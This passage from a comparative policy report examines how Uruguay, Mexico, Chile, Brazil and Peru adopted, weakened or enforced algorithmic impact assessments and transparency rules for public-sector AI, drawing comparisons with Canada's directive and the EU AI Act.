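The Uruguayan agency's duties come from other laws. Agesic's *Recomendaciones sobre Transparencia Algorítmica* (2024) explain that a 2020 decree requires public bodies to assess the effects on data protection when an AI project involves personal data. Under the data protection law, a body that uses personal data for automated profiling must tell people which criteria, processes and software it uses. If someone exercises this right, the body must respond within five working days. A separate 2008 law makes information about public bodies' algorithms public in principle, so anyone can ask for it.

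A Uruguayan claimant who has waited six weeks in the slow queue may be better off than a Canadian one, because the Canadian duty to explain probably doesn't cover delays. In Uruguay, the claimant could ask for the sorting criteria if the sorting counts as profiling, which seems likely when software uses personal data to predict whose claim needs checking. The claimant would have this right even if Agesic had never published the guide.

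Agesic warns that a confidentiality clause between a public body and its supplier may prevent the body from releasing information. But the Uruguayan guide does not prompt teams to negotiate access to proprietary software, which Canadian departments must secure.

### Whether anyone has used the guide

No Uruguayan agency appears to have published a completed assessment. Agesic doesn't ask for a copy, so some agencies may have filled in the guide privately. The guide could have influenced a few projects this way, though there is no evidence that it did.

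The most useful evidence about AI in the Uruguayan state comes from Agesic's *Relevamiento de casos de uso de aplicación de inteligencia artificial*, a survey that ran from December 2023 to May 2024. Agesic and the public information authority sent a form to 60 bodies, and 22 replied. Thirteen of these reported 27 AI projects between them. Eight were in operation, and the rest were in development, in testing or discontinued. In nine of the 27, no person took part in the final decision. Some of those nine may have been harmless, since the survey included chatbots and virtual assistants, but an impact assessment is meant to establish whether they were.

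The survey summary covers technology, teams, human involvement and practical difficulties, but gives no figures on impact assessments. Because 38 bodies did not reply, even complete answers from the rest would have left out most of the bodies surveyed.

Agesic's later work did more for transparency than for assessment. According to OECD/CAF, the 2020 national strategy committed Uruguay to standards for analysing, monitoring and auditing the impact of public-sector algorithms. In its *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital*, Agesic presented its plans as first steps in a process it would keep developing. The 2024 recommendations encourage public bodies to report AI projects to a public observatory, including the problem each system addresses, its training data, its degree of automation and the difficulties the team met. The list doesn't include an impact assessment.

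The recommendations mention AIAs in a short passage near the end. Public bodies "must" assess data protection when they use personal data, and Agesic also "recommends" an AIA, referring them to the 2020 guide. Four years later, the assessment was still voluntary and the agency was still using the same questions.

A lack of technical capacity can't be the whole explanation. OECD/CAF name Uruguay and Colombia as the region's leaders on AI in government. Uruguay had a working data protection authority and had already made one kind of impact assessment compulsory by decree. It could have added algorithmic assessments to that decree, or at least asked agencies to send completed guides to the observatory. Neither step would have required Agesic to test any software itself.

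### How the original changed

Canada's questionnaire kept growing after Uruguay copied it. In *Public Policies and Artificial Intelligence*, a list of good practices from the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, Hernández counted 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation in the Canadian version. That total of 81 was already well above the 48 in Uruguay's entire questionnaire.

By August 2024, Canadian departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Kaye interviewed two members of the Treasury Board team responsible for the tool. One of them, Benoit Deshaies, thought the assessments had improved over five years. IT departments often ran the early ones, and the team found that quality improved when lawyers and programme specialists took part. The team had also added questions about personal and de-identified data. Departments don't have to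 work with the team, but it holds monthly online meetings to answer their questions and comment on their assessments.

These officials could revise the questionnaire based on how departments had used it. Agesic provided an address for queries but received no completed assessments to learn from. That may be why the guide stayed the same, though changing priorities or a staff shortage could also explain it. The lack of a duty to submit or publish assessments affects public accountability, and it also leaves the agency in charge with no easy way to find out which questions confuse people.

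Keeping a translation up to date takes work even when the original is free. Someone has to notice each Canadian revision, translate it, check that it fits local law and decide whether to accept any new weights. Canadian departments have to follow the changes, but no one sets a deadline for updating a foreign copy. When the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat introduced a new questionnaire, it kept the previous one available only until December 31, 2025.

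Governments can also copy different versions of the same tool. The Inter-American Development Bank's software catalogue offers Latin American institutions version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's questionnaire, which has around 80 questions. A ministry that adopted this version would have a more complete form than Uruguay's, but an older one than Canada now uses. An international survey might list all three countries as having an "algorithmic impact assessment" even though their questions and scores differ.

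### Mexico's copy of a draft

Mexico's government published its guide in November 2018, shortly before a new president took office on December 1. Canada's directive took effect the following April. OECD/CAF describe the Mexican guide as based on Canada's directive and AIA, so it must have drawn on drafts.

The structure of Mexico's guide supports this. In 2018, Corriveau listed five areas that the draft Canadian assessment would score: the impact on individuals, businesses and communities; the impact on government operations; the complexity of the system; data management; and procedural fairness. Mexico's guide also scores five areas. Two are almost the same as Canada's: the impact on individuals, companies and society, and the impact on government operations. A third covers the use and management of data. The other two, "process" and the system's autonomy and functionality, correspond more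 loosely to fairness and complexity. Canada later replaced its five scores with a raw impact score and a mitigation score, while Mexico's guide kept the five-part design.

Mexico also adapted the scoring. A multiplier raises the score for each answer according to how many areas the answer involves, including physical or mental effects, user experience, regulations, operations and reputation. An answer that involves both people's health and an agency's reputation therefore counts for more than one that involves health alone. It seems odd to give more weight to a harm because it would also damage the agency's reputation, though this might persuade some managers to take the harm seriously.

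The guide then assigns a level from I to IV. A system reaches Level IV if its impact is high or very high in at least two of the five areas, including the socio-economic one. In one respect this is better than Canada's later method of adding up all the points, because low scores elsewhere can't cancel out serious harm to people. But such harm isn't enough by itself, so if the housing-benefit software had a very high socio-economic impact and moderate scores in the other four areas, it would stay below Level IV.

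At Level IV, OECD/CAF list these requirements:

- Before launch, the agency registers the system with the government's Digital Government Unit, reports on ethical concerns and possible unplanned uses, and sets aside resources to study the system's impact.
- While the system is in use, the agency tests it every three months and publishes information about the training data and the design of the model.
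- After decisions, the agency explains to users how and why it reached them, including the variables and logic involved, and publishes figures on effectiveness every six months.

Some of these are stricter than the Canadian equivalents. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, a draft that predates the final directive, would have required explanations at the higher levels to include the variables behind a decision, and a yearly report on effectiveness. The final 2019 directive required only a "meaningful" explanation and set no timetable for the reports. Mexico copied the draft, and so kept a requirement that Canada weakened before it became binding.

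Mexico left out the provisions that would have given outsiders power over a project. Under the Canadian draft, a Level IV system needed approval from both a technology review board and the Treasury Board. It also needed either at least two outside reviewers or specifications published in a peer-reviewed journal. The Mexican list requires no approval or outside review. An agency registers its system and submits a report, but the Digital Government Unit has no stated power to refuse. Kahn-Freund's theory would predict this kind of dilution, since testing and reporting leave an agency in charge of its own project.

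The guide has less legal force than its list of requirements suggests. The OECD's AI policy database entry, *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems*, classifies the guide as self-regulation, a category for codes of conduct, guidelines and standards. One of the guide's stated objectives is to ensure due process by letting people dispute decisions made by AI systems, but its Level IV requirements include no procedure for doing so. If an agency ignored the guide, a claimant would have to rely on ordinary Mexican law.

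According to the same entry, nobody had evaluated the guide by September 2022, almost four years after publication. Agencies may still have used it, since an agency could complete an assessment without anyone studying the policy as a whole. But OECD/CAF also found it unclear whether the new administration supported the guide, and no completed Mexican assessment seems to be public. The officials who wrote the guide had only days or weeks to persuade agencies to use it, and their successors had no obligation to continue.

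Mexico's federal government has since returned to general principles. On January 29, 2026, the science ministry and a new digital agency presented Secihti's *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026), a declaration of ethics and good practice for using and developing AI. Like the 2018 guide, it depends on officials' willingness to follow it.

### The case for a voluntary guide

Guides like these still have the advantage of costing very little, especially when another government has already written the questions and given away the software. The OECD's catalogue of public innovation tools lists the Government of Canada's 2019 questionnaire as taking at least 35 minutes. Even several days of a careful team's time would be a small expense compared with a benefits system that might run for ten years.

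A guide can also teach people who have never assessed software. Hernández calls Uruguay's guide "a simple, useful tool" and includes it among nine good practices from around the world. The entry gives no example of an agency using the guide, so Hernández is judging its design. The survey offers some indirect support for that judgement. Uneven or inadequate data was among the difficulties Uruguayan teams reported most often, and the guide has eight questions on data quality. In 22 of the 27 projects, the teams included both technical staff and people who knew the subject, the mix that the Canadian officials recommend. If those people met to discuss their answers, they might well catch problems that a programmer would miss. Agesic made that meeting optional, although most of the learning would probably happen there.

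Another argument is that guidance can adapt more easily than law. OECD/CAF note that Latin American administrations pay close attention to the letter of the law, and warn that legislation on algorithmic bias could become outdated or discourage officials from trying new approaches. This is a reasonable concern about detailed statutes, but officials who follow the law so closely may also be the least likely to spend time on a form that no law requires.

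The flexibility has also made little difference so far. Agesic could have changed its guide at any time without going through parliament, but in 2024 it was still recommending the 2020 questions. Canada's binding directive changed repeatedly over the same period. Its 2019 text included an automatic review every six months. The reviews came less often than that, but the clause gave officials a standing reason to reopen the rules, and Uruguay could have copied it with little effort.

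## Chile: a transparency rule that became a recommendation, and duties written into purchasing

While Uruguay and Mexico adapted Canada's questionnaire, Chile developed its own tools. GobLab, a laboratory in the School of Government at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, did much of the work. It has worked with the Consejo para la Transparencia (the Transparency Council), the autonomous public body that enforces Chile's freedom-of-information law, and with ChileCompra, the state's purchasing agency. The Council planned to order public bodies to disclose their automated decision systems, and ChileCompra had already made them include ethical requirements in their contracts, but by August 2024 both were only giving advice.

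### GobLab's three tools

GobLab offers agencies an algorithmic impact assessment, a tool for measuring bias and a transparency sheet. *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información*, a presentation by the laboratory's director, Hermosilla, describes the impact assessment as a way to anticipate risks. The bias tool checks whether a model treats groups of people differently. The transparency sheet has 44 questions in nine sections and produces a PDF that an agency can publish or keep for its records.

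The tools are open source, and grants pay for the work. IDB Lab, the innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank, funded the wider project on ethical algorithms. Chile's national research agency funded the bias tool and the transparency sheet, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable*. Another project, running from November 2025 to November 2027, is extending the tools.

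No agency has to use any of them. When the science and finance ministries launched the sheet and the bias tool, they invited public bodies to join a pilot.

Hermosilla's presentation credits no foreign source for the tools, so it is unclear whether the impact assessment drew on Canada's. The laboratory's research does discuss foreign models. *Transparencia algorítmica en el sector público* (Garrido, Lapostol and Hermosilla, 2021), a study with the Council, described three ways of making governments disclose their algorithms. France had put the duty in a statute, Canada in a directive that binds federal departments, and New Zealand in a charter that agencies could choose to sign. Chile had no equivalent, and the study proposed that the Council use its power to instruct agencies.

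### The study and the pilot

Agencies seemed unlikely to disclose much voluntarily. Hermosilla reports that information requests about seven automated systems in 2019 produced only one complete answer. For the 2021 study, the Council asked 870 public bodies to list their systems in a spreadsheet. A third took part and reported 219 systems, but the researchers excluded 59% of these because they were not decision systems. Many just stored records or handled online forms.

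Officials also made the opposite mistake of denying that they had decision systems. The researchers wrote to 14 bodies whose denials conflicted with public information, and none replied. The Council's final count was 92 systems in 42 institutions, which is probably too low because many bodies never answered. These errors would also affect impact assessments, because an official who can't tell a decision system from a database won't know when an assessment is required.

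In *Chile's road to algorithmic transparency*, a guest article for OECD OPSI, the university and the Council announced a "General Instruction" for 2023 that would require more than a thousand public agencies to report the algorithms they used to serve the population. Agencies and civil society groups had already tested a draft, and the drafters had adjusted it because some of the information was hard to collect. The pilot covered seven algorithms in four public organisations, according to Indice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*.

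The Council's records show that its board unanimously approved a set of recommendations on August 1, 2024, published as Resolution 372 (Consejo para la Transparencia, 2024). Indice Latam, however, quotes GobLab's director as saying that the final regulation came out in 2023.

| | Instruction announced for 2023 | Recommendations of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Place on an agency's website | With the disclosures the law requires ("active transparency") | With voluntary disclosures ("proactive transparency") |
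| Basic facts | Name, version, supplier, service, purpose, logic, personal data, profiling, complaints channel | The same |
| Further detail | Not mentioned | Type of model, training data, factors behind a refusal, links to any impact assessments |

The announcement only summarised the draft, so the draft may already have included the further detail. Either way, the recommendation kept the questions but removed the obligation to answer them.

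The recommendations cover any computer system that helps an official make a decision or replaces the official, whether or not it uses AI. The housing-benefit software would qualify, since one of the Council's examples is a system that filters applications for a housing subsidy. The recommendations exclude pilots and spreadsheets, so a Chilean ministry could argue that they don't cover a tool like Canada's Chinook. They have no impact levels and don't call for an impact assessment. An agency is asked only to link to an assessment if one exists, and it can enter "not available" if it doesn't have the information.

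### Why it ended as a recommendation

The Council's documents show how the planned instruction became a recommendation, but not why. Chile's transparency law gives the Council one power to issue general instructions and another to make recommendations. The preamble to Resolution 372 cites both, but the board used only the power to recommend. The considerations the Council lists include the rapid evolution of the technology, comments on earlier drafts, and bills on AI and data protection then before Congress. The Council doesn't mention the planned instruction or give a reason for dropping it.

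The move from active to proactive transparency comes closest to explaining why the rule became a recommendation. In its guide to the recommendations, the Consejo para la Transparencia (2025) defines proactive transparency as publishing relevant information that the law does not require agencies to publish. The Council's lawyers may have doubted that an instruction could add algorithms to the list of what agencies must publish by law, but this is a guess.

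The Council may also have come to prefer softer rules. In Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Algoritmos en el Estado* (2025), the Council's president favoured flexible tools such as principles, incentives and sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). That column is weak evidence of the motive because it appeared more than a year after the decision. The Council also hadn't given up on binding rules in general, since Consejo para la Transparencia's *Memoria CPLT 2025* (2026) lists a general instruction on budget transparency among the year's work, next to the guide on algorithms.

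The guide says that agencies can adopt the recommendations in part, for example by publishing a few systems and leaving the rest for later. It also says that the ordinary transparency law still applies. Under that law, anyone can request a system's manual or technical specifications, and Resolution 372 states that technical complexity is not a legal ground for secrecy. As in Uruguay, an older information law gives people rights that the newer document doesn't.

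### What the Council found when it checked

In September 2025 the Council tested both the recommendations and the older law. Its auditors posed as a member of the public and sent information requests to 18 central government bodies that seemed to use automated systems for benefits or services (Consejo para la Transparencia, *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica*, 2026). Ten bodies reported a total of 14 systems, though one said its system was no longer in use. Six of the nine bodies with current systems had no algorithmic transparency page.

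The auditors also looked for such pages elsewhere and found ten in all. Seven belonged to bodies that reported having no systems. The other three, from the social evaluation office, the pensions institute and the insolvency regulator, described systems and were fairly complete. A year after the recommendations came out, these were the only three bodies the auditors had found that followed them in substance.

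The information requests got more answers, but not always good ones. Five bodies left out part of what the auditors had asked for, and two withheld documents. The agricultural development institute was still working out whether its systems counted as automated. The science ministry had no documents about its "open data robot" and explained that the ministerial team behind it had left in March 2022.

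The auditors also requested impact assessments or transparency sheets from bodies that had taken part in GobLab's repository of public algorithms. Only four bodies had an impact assessment, progress report, audit or similar document, and the Council's conclusions count these together, so they don't confirm that any agency has completed GobLab's impact assessment. No completed one appears to be public.

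### How a contract can carry a duty

With IDB Lab's support, ChileCompra and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez wrote standard bidding documents for data science and AI projects. ChileCompra issued them in December 2022, and agencies had to use them for about a year. The OECD's tool catalogue describes them under *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos de ciencia*.

This arrangement doesn't need an AI regulator. The agency puts a requirement in the tender, such as a bias analysis, and the company that wins the contract must deliver it. If the company doesn't, the agency can use the ordinary remedies for a broken contract, such as withholding payment. The Chilean documents also covered access to systems, security and the deletion of data when the contract ended. They let the agency ask for an independent audit if an algorithm might disadvantage groups that Chile's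 anti-discrimination law protects.

Reisman and colleagues had also wanted agencies to set their terms before signing a contract. A state could attach similar conditions when it buys access to a frontier model, if the company wants the state's business enough to accept them.

But a contract has a narrower reach than a law. A claimant waiting for rent money is not a party to the contract and can't enforce its audit clause. Requirements in bidding documents presumably also don't cover software that an agency builds itself or buys without a tender.

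Only two of the 14 systems in the Council's audit came through tenders, and one of those contracts covered the upkeep of 15 information systems rather than the purchase of an AI model. Seven systems involved no outside party, three came from suppliers the agency had chosen directly, and agencies didn't say how they obtained the other two. The sample is small and some of the systems may be older than the bidding documents, but the audit suggests that procurement rules alone would miss most of the software that makes decisions about Chileans.

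### Price against fairness at SUSESO

Both tenders came from SUSESO, the social security regulator, which hears appeals over sick-leave pay. Kaye (2024), in *When Purchasing AI*, interviewed Rodrigo Moya, who manages SUSESO's technology projects. About 80 people there were processing around 200,000 claims a year, most of them from people on lower incomes. In 2023 SUSESO used the bidding documents to hire one vendor to build a model for sick-leave claims and another to audit an existing model for mental health claims.

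Moya told Kaye that the documents gave more weight to price and competition than to responsible AI. He would have preferred them to give more weight to a vendor's experience in protecting data, reducing bias and explaining models.

The weights given to price and fairness can decide which vendor wins. In an invented example, one vendor scores 100 for price and 50 for its work on fairness, while another scores 80 and 90. If price counts for 60% of the total, the second vendor wins by 84 to 80. At 70%, the first, cheaper vendor wins by 85 to 83. A fairness criterion that a bidder can offset with a discount is therefore weaker than a minimum standard that every bidder has to meet, though nothing in Moya's account shows that SUSESO ended up with a worse vendor.

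Moya also saw benefits. The documents made suppliers analyse impacts and write up the results, and they helped convince colleagues in units such as finance that this work mattered. He admitted the obligation had pushed him to spend time on ethical questions despite deadlines and a tight budget.

SUSESO also provides the best evidence that anyone uses GobLab's tools. According to Moya, it evaluated both models with the transparency sheet and the bias tool. Kaye mentions two measures that the evaluations used, the statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio. If the housing-benefit software put 60% of claimants with steady wages in the fast queue but only 45% of those with irregular earnings, the difference would be 15 percentage points and the ratio 0.75, but neither number would show whether the gap is justified.

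Moya worried that a good result could be used to argue for removing people from the decision altogether. The bidding documents contained no guidance on this, whereas Canada's directive requires a human decision at Levels III and IV.

The public has seen little of this work. SUSESO was one of the six bodies without an algorithmic transparency page. When the Council's auditors asked for evaluations, the agency named a final report that the vendor had written for it under the 55.2-million-peso sick-leave contract, but did not attach the report. It also refused to release the manual for one of its two systems, saying that disclosure would interfere with its supervisory work.

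### Whether the duties are still in force

ChileCompra revoked the bidding documents in December 2023, along with other templates, to adapt them to a new procurement law. Nothing suggests that it was targeting the ethical requirements, but no replacement seems to have appeared. *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a catalogue entry from Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, lists the documents as mandatory but no longer in force. The Council apparently missed the change, since its 2026 audit still refers agencies to the revoked documents.

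Only advice remains, which ChileCompra first issued in December 2023 and updated in March 2026. The OECD classifies it as non-binding in its entry on *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026). The advice suggests contract clauses on algorithmic audits, data protection impact assessments and security. A vendor that signs such a clause is bound by it, but agencies no longer have to ask for one. A project manager in Moya's position would have to persuade the finance unit without a rule to cite.

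New legislation could restore some of these duties. Chile has passed a data protection law that creates an enforcement agency, but Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) reports that in October a Senate committee gave initial approval to a delay until December 2027.

President Kast's government announced in August 2026 that it would replace the whole text of the AI bill, which followed the European Union's focus on preventing risk, with one closer to the approaches of the United States and Singapore, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) reported that the bill was still moving through the Senate in November.

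## Brazil and Peru: impact assessment written into statute beside the European risk categories

The version of Chile's AI bill that President Kast's government wants to replace was one of several Latin American texts that borrowed from the European Union. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* summarises an analysis by the International Bar Association that puts Brazil, Peru and El Salvador in the same group. Brazil and Peru both combined the EU's categories of risky uses with an impact assessment, in rules that cover companies as well as ministries. If Brazil's bill became law, it would apply to banks, unlike the Canadian Treasury Board's directive.

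### The European model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI mainly by use. It bans a few uses, such as inferring the emotions of employees or pupils without a medical or safety reason. High-risk uses are legal but carry extra duties. Some involve the safety of regulated products such as medical devices. The others are listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes hardly any duties for most other AI software. General-purpose AI models have separate rules.

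A Canadian team adds up points to find its system's impact level, whereas a European lawyer checks whether the system's use is listed in the annex. A foreign ministry can copy a list more easily than a score because a list has no weights to adjust. A list also avoids a problem in Canada, where a team can get a lower score because it doesn't know where its training data came from. But the extra duties don't apply to a harmful use that nobody thought to list.

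The housing-benefit software is a borderline case. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, but it doesn't mention deciding who has to wait six weeks. A program that follows fixed rules written by staff would probably not count as AI under the Act, although Canada's directive would cover it.

The EU's closest equivalent to an AIA is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the Act. Public bodies and private providers of public services must complete one before they first use a high-risk system listed in Annex III, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. Any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, must do the same.

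The organisation describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people it will affect. It then sets out the specific harms those people may suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. If the benefits software counts as high-risk, the office would have to consider whether claimants with irregular earnings might miss a rent payment, and explain how staff could move them to the fast queue. The organisation must update the assessment when any of this changes.

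The office then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, on a template from the EU's AI Office, and doesn't have to wait for approval. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the findings, though police and migration entries are not public. The Act sets fines for breaching the general duties of organisations that use high-risk AI (Article 26) but not for breaching Article 27, so the penalty for a missing assessment depends on national law.

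No European office has to do any of this yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU published an amending regulation on July 24, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 27, so it postpones the impact assessment by 16 months. The amendments also added two bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

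### Brazil's bill

In 2022 the president of Brazil's Senate set up a commission of jurists to help draft a replacement for three earlier AI bills. The draft in the commission's report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final*, became Bill 2338/2023. The Senate passed a revised version on December 10, 2024, in a symbolic vote that left no formal record of individual votes, as Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* reported.

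The categories are recognisably European, with some additions. Vilela notes that the Senate text bans AI that makes criminal predictions and systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems, so the ban on autonomous weapons is a Brazilian addition. The high-risk list includes recruitment, education, health and access to essential public services.

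The algorithmic impact assessment has its own section in the Senate text, and other parts of the bill provide the supervision and penalties.

| Clause | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Who must do it | The developer or the organisation using a high-risk system, depending on its role in the supply chain |
| When | Before the system goes on the market or into use, with regular updates |
| Content | Effects on fundamental rights, measures to prevent, reduce or reverse harm, and measures to increase benefits |
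| Publication | The conclusions are public, except for trade secrets |
| Supervision | The data protection authority (ANPD) coordinates a national system in which sector regulators oversee their own industries |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per breach; authorities can also suspend a system |

On paper, the Brazilian bill's assessment duty is stronger than Article 27 of the EU AI Act. The EU puts the duty only on certain organisations that use AI, while the Brazilian bill also covers developers and reaches private companies in every high-risk area. It makes the conclusions of assessments public for both companies and government bodies. A company that skipped the assessment could be fined under the bill itself.

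The limits on fines, 2% of revenue in Brazil with a cap of 50 million reais, come from Brazil's own data protection law. A company with revenue of 1 billion reais in Brazil could be fined up to 20 million. For a company with 10 billion, 2% would be 200 million, so the cap would reduce the maximum fine to 50 million, or 0.5% of revenue. The largest technology companies would therefore face the lowest maximum fines relative to their revenue.

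The Senate weakened the bill before passing it. The 2023 version required every supplier to do a preliminary assessment of its system's risk. Under the Senate text, this is good practice for most systems and mandatory only for general-purpose and generative AI. A company that never checks its risk category may not realise that it must do a full impact assessment. The 2023 version also specified in more detail what the full assessment must cover, including the likelihood and severity of harm, the number of people affected and the results of tests. The Senate text leaves more of this to regulators. Senators also removed social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list.

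The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, does not appear to have published its version of the bill, so outsiders cannot yet see what it would keep or compare its impact assessment with the Senate's. A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a digital rights group. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote in June 2026. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate before going ahead. Agreement matters because a bill that the Chamber amends has to go back to the Senate.

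Critics told the Chamber what they thought was missing. In its written contribution, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) asked for a set procedure for impact assessments. At one hearing, the linguist Júlio Araújo argued that an assessment should require data broken down by race, gender and territory, according to a summary by the Câmara dos Deputados. Araújo also criticised the bill for putting "the human person" at its centre without saying who that person is, for example whether they are Black or Indigenous. Johnson and Heidari's experiment gives this concern some support, since the students seemed to notice the harms that their questionnaire listed. A Brazilian company could report that its hiring software is fair on average without checking how it treats Black applicants from poor districts.

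In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had delayed the bill further, postponing the vote until after the autumn elections. By early December 2026 the Chamber had apparently still not voted, so two years after the Senate passed the bill, no Brazilian company or ministry owes an assessment under it.

### Peru's law and its regulation

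Peru moved faster than Brazil and passed a lighter law, Law 31814 of July 2023, which promotes the use of AI for economic and social development. Its principles, as listed by the law firm Morrison Foerster, include privacy and security standards based on risk. The law put the prime minister's office in charge and left the details to a regulation, Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025). The Observatorio Legislativo CELE, which tracks legislation in the region, says the regulation broadly follows the EU model and contains the most important rules. The impact assessment is less secure in the decree than it would be in the law itself, because a later government could amend the decree without going through Congress.

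The decree bans manipulative AI, mass surveillance without a legal basis, social scoring that leads to discriminatory results, and predicting crimes from someone's personality or profile. It also bans AI that can kill without human supervision in civilian settings, which the EU's list does not mention. High-risk uses include managing critical infrastructure, hiring and firing, credit scoring, access to health care and the assessment of children in schools.

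The Peruvian wording suits the housing-benefit software better than the European wording does. The decree covers AI that determines access to social programmes or the *orden de priorización* (order of priority). A system that only decides who waits would therefore be high-risk in Peru, if it counted as AI. Whoever adapted this item seems to have considered how benefits offices work.

Copying also changed the effect of the EU's rule on inferring emotions. The EU bans the practice at work and in schools, except for medical and safety purposes. A system that qualifies for the exception is still high-risk, because Annex III lists emotion recognition separately. Peru's decree puts nearly the same sentence, including the exception, in its list of high-risk uses. An employer in Peru may therefore infer workers' emotions, subject to the high-risk duties. Systems used for medical or safety purposes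 are excepted from this item, so they may have no high-risk duties unless another item covers them.

Peru's rules on live facial recognition leave out a safeguard in the European AI Act. The Act lets police identify people in public spaces in real time only for narrow purposes. Police must first get approval from a court or an independent authority, except in urgent cases, when approval can come afterwards. In principle, they must also complete the fundamental rights impact assessment beforehand. Peru's decree bans real-time biometric identification for categorising people in public spaces, but exempts preliminary investigations into a long list of crimes, including extortion, money laundering and illegal mining. The article containing this exemption doesn't require a judge's approval.

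### Who has to assess in Peru, and from when

Under Peru's decree, public bodies must carry out an impact analysis before they develop or introduce a high-risk system. They have to identify risks to fundamental rights, check that the system won't perpetuate inequality or bias, and fix any problems before the final launch. The analysis is voluntary for companies, although *IA en el Perú* (2025), a critique by the Peruvian digital rights group Hiperderecho, lists it as a duty for both. Companies that do the analysis must keep the file for at least three years, and the government promises to promote some form of recognition for them.

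Companies still have other duties. If a Peruvian bank uses AI to score borrowers, it must keep a record of the system's data, logic and expected social effects, tell customers about the system, and have trained staff who can overrule it. A European bank doing the same will also have to assess the effects on borrowers' rights and send the results to an authority.

Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reports that the decree took effect on January 22, 2026. The bans have applied since then. The duties on transparency, human oversight and impact analysis start in stages, counted from the decree's publication in September 2025.

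| From | Public bodies | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Central government, Congress, courts and autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
| September 2027 | Regional governments, public universities, the social health insurer and state companies | Transport, commerce and labour; small firms |
| September 2028 | Municipalities of types A to C | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
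| September 2029 | | All other uses |
| Optional | Municipalities of types D to G | |

As the last row shows, municipalities of types D to G can decide whether to apply the rules, according to their resources, an open acknowledgment that some offices lack the capacity to comply. Giving them this choice is more honest than imposing a duty that they would ignore, but it leaves their residents with less protection from the same software.

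Peru's assessment requirement also took effect before the European one it copies. Peruvian ministries have had to assess new high-risk systems since September 2026, while European ministries have until December 2027, so Peruvian officials have no completed European assessments under Article 27 to learn from. Spain has used the extra time to prepare its public bodies. In November 2026 it published the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), which includes examples of high-risk systems and advice on buying AI. Peru's decree requires the government to issue further rules on how to do the impact analysis, but sets no deadline for them.

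### An authority that promotes, advises and supervises

The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office, is in charge. It can demand information, send recommendations and technical warnings, and give binding opinions on what the rules mean. It also runs a centre that helps public bodies design and train AI systems. It might therefore help a ministry build its benefits software and later have to decide whether the ministry had assessed the software properly.

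The decree gives the secretariat no extra money and sets no minimum number of staff for supervision. Each body involved has to pay for compliance from its existing budget. Reisman and colleagues warned in 2018 that assessment could become an unfunded burden, and Peru has made the lack of extra funding an explicit condition.

The decree gives the secretariat no power to fine anyone or stop a launch. The secretariat reports public officials who break the rules to the Comptroller General, the state's auditor, and refers other suspected violations to the competent authority. Individuals can also raise an alert online or complain to bodies such as the data protection authority, which can impose fines under its own law. This arrangement works reasonably well when a system misuses personal data. But if a ministry handles the data lawfully and skips the impact analysis, it has broken only the AI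 decree, and enforcement depends on what the Comptroller decides to do.

The decree contains no penalties, though companies may think it does. A column by Aynosa (2026), in *IA y regulación en Perú*, warned them of fines and the suspension of AI operations, which would have to come from another law. A bill before the Congreso de la República would make breaches of the AI law and its regulation punishable under each sector's rules, which suggests that its drafters also saw a gap. Another bill, by the congresswoman Medina Hermosilla, would create a public register in which suppliers would have to enter each high-risk system before putting it on the market.

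There is little evidence yet of how the rules work in practice. The first deadline for companies in the five priority sectors passed on September 10, 2026 (Montezuma, 2026, *Tablero digital 2026*). No Peruvian body appears to have published an impact analysis, but the decree doesn't require publication, so unpublished ones may exist.

At least one dispute shows that people have begun to question official uses of AI. Indecopi, the consumer protection and competition agency, has used AI in some investigations that can lead to penalties. Rosales Diaz (2026), in *Uso de IA en procesos sancionadores*, reported in July that a document from the prime minister's office had reopened the debate over this practice, and that specialists disagreed about whether the law allowed it. Indecopi is also one of the agencies to which the decree directs people who believe an AI system has harmed them.

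### Do lists of risky uses travel more easily than inspectors?

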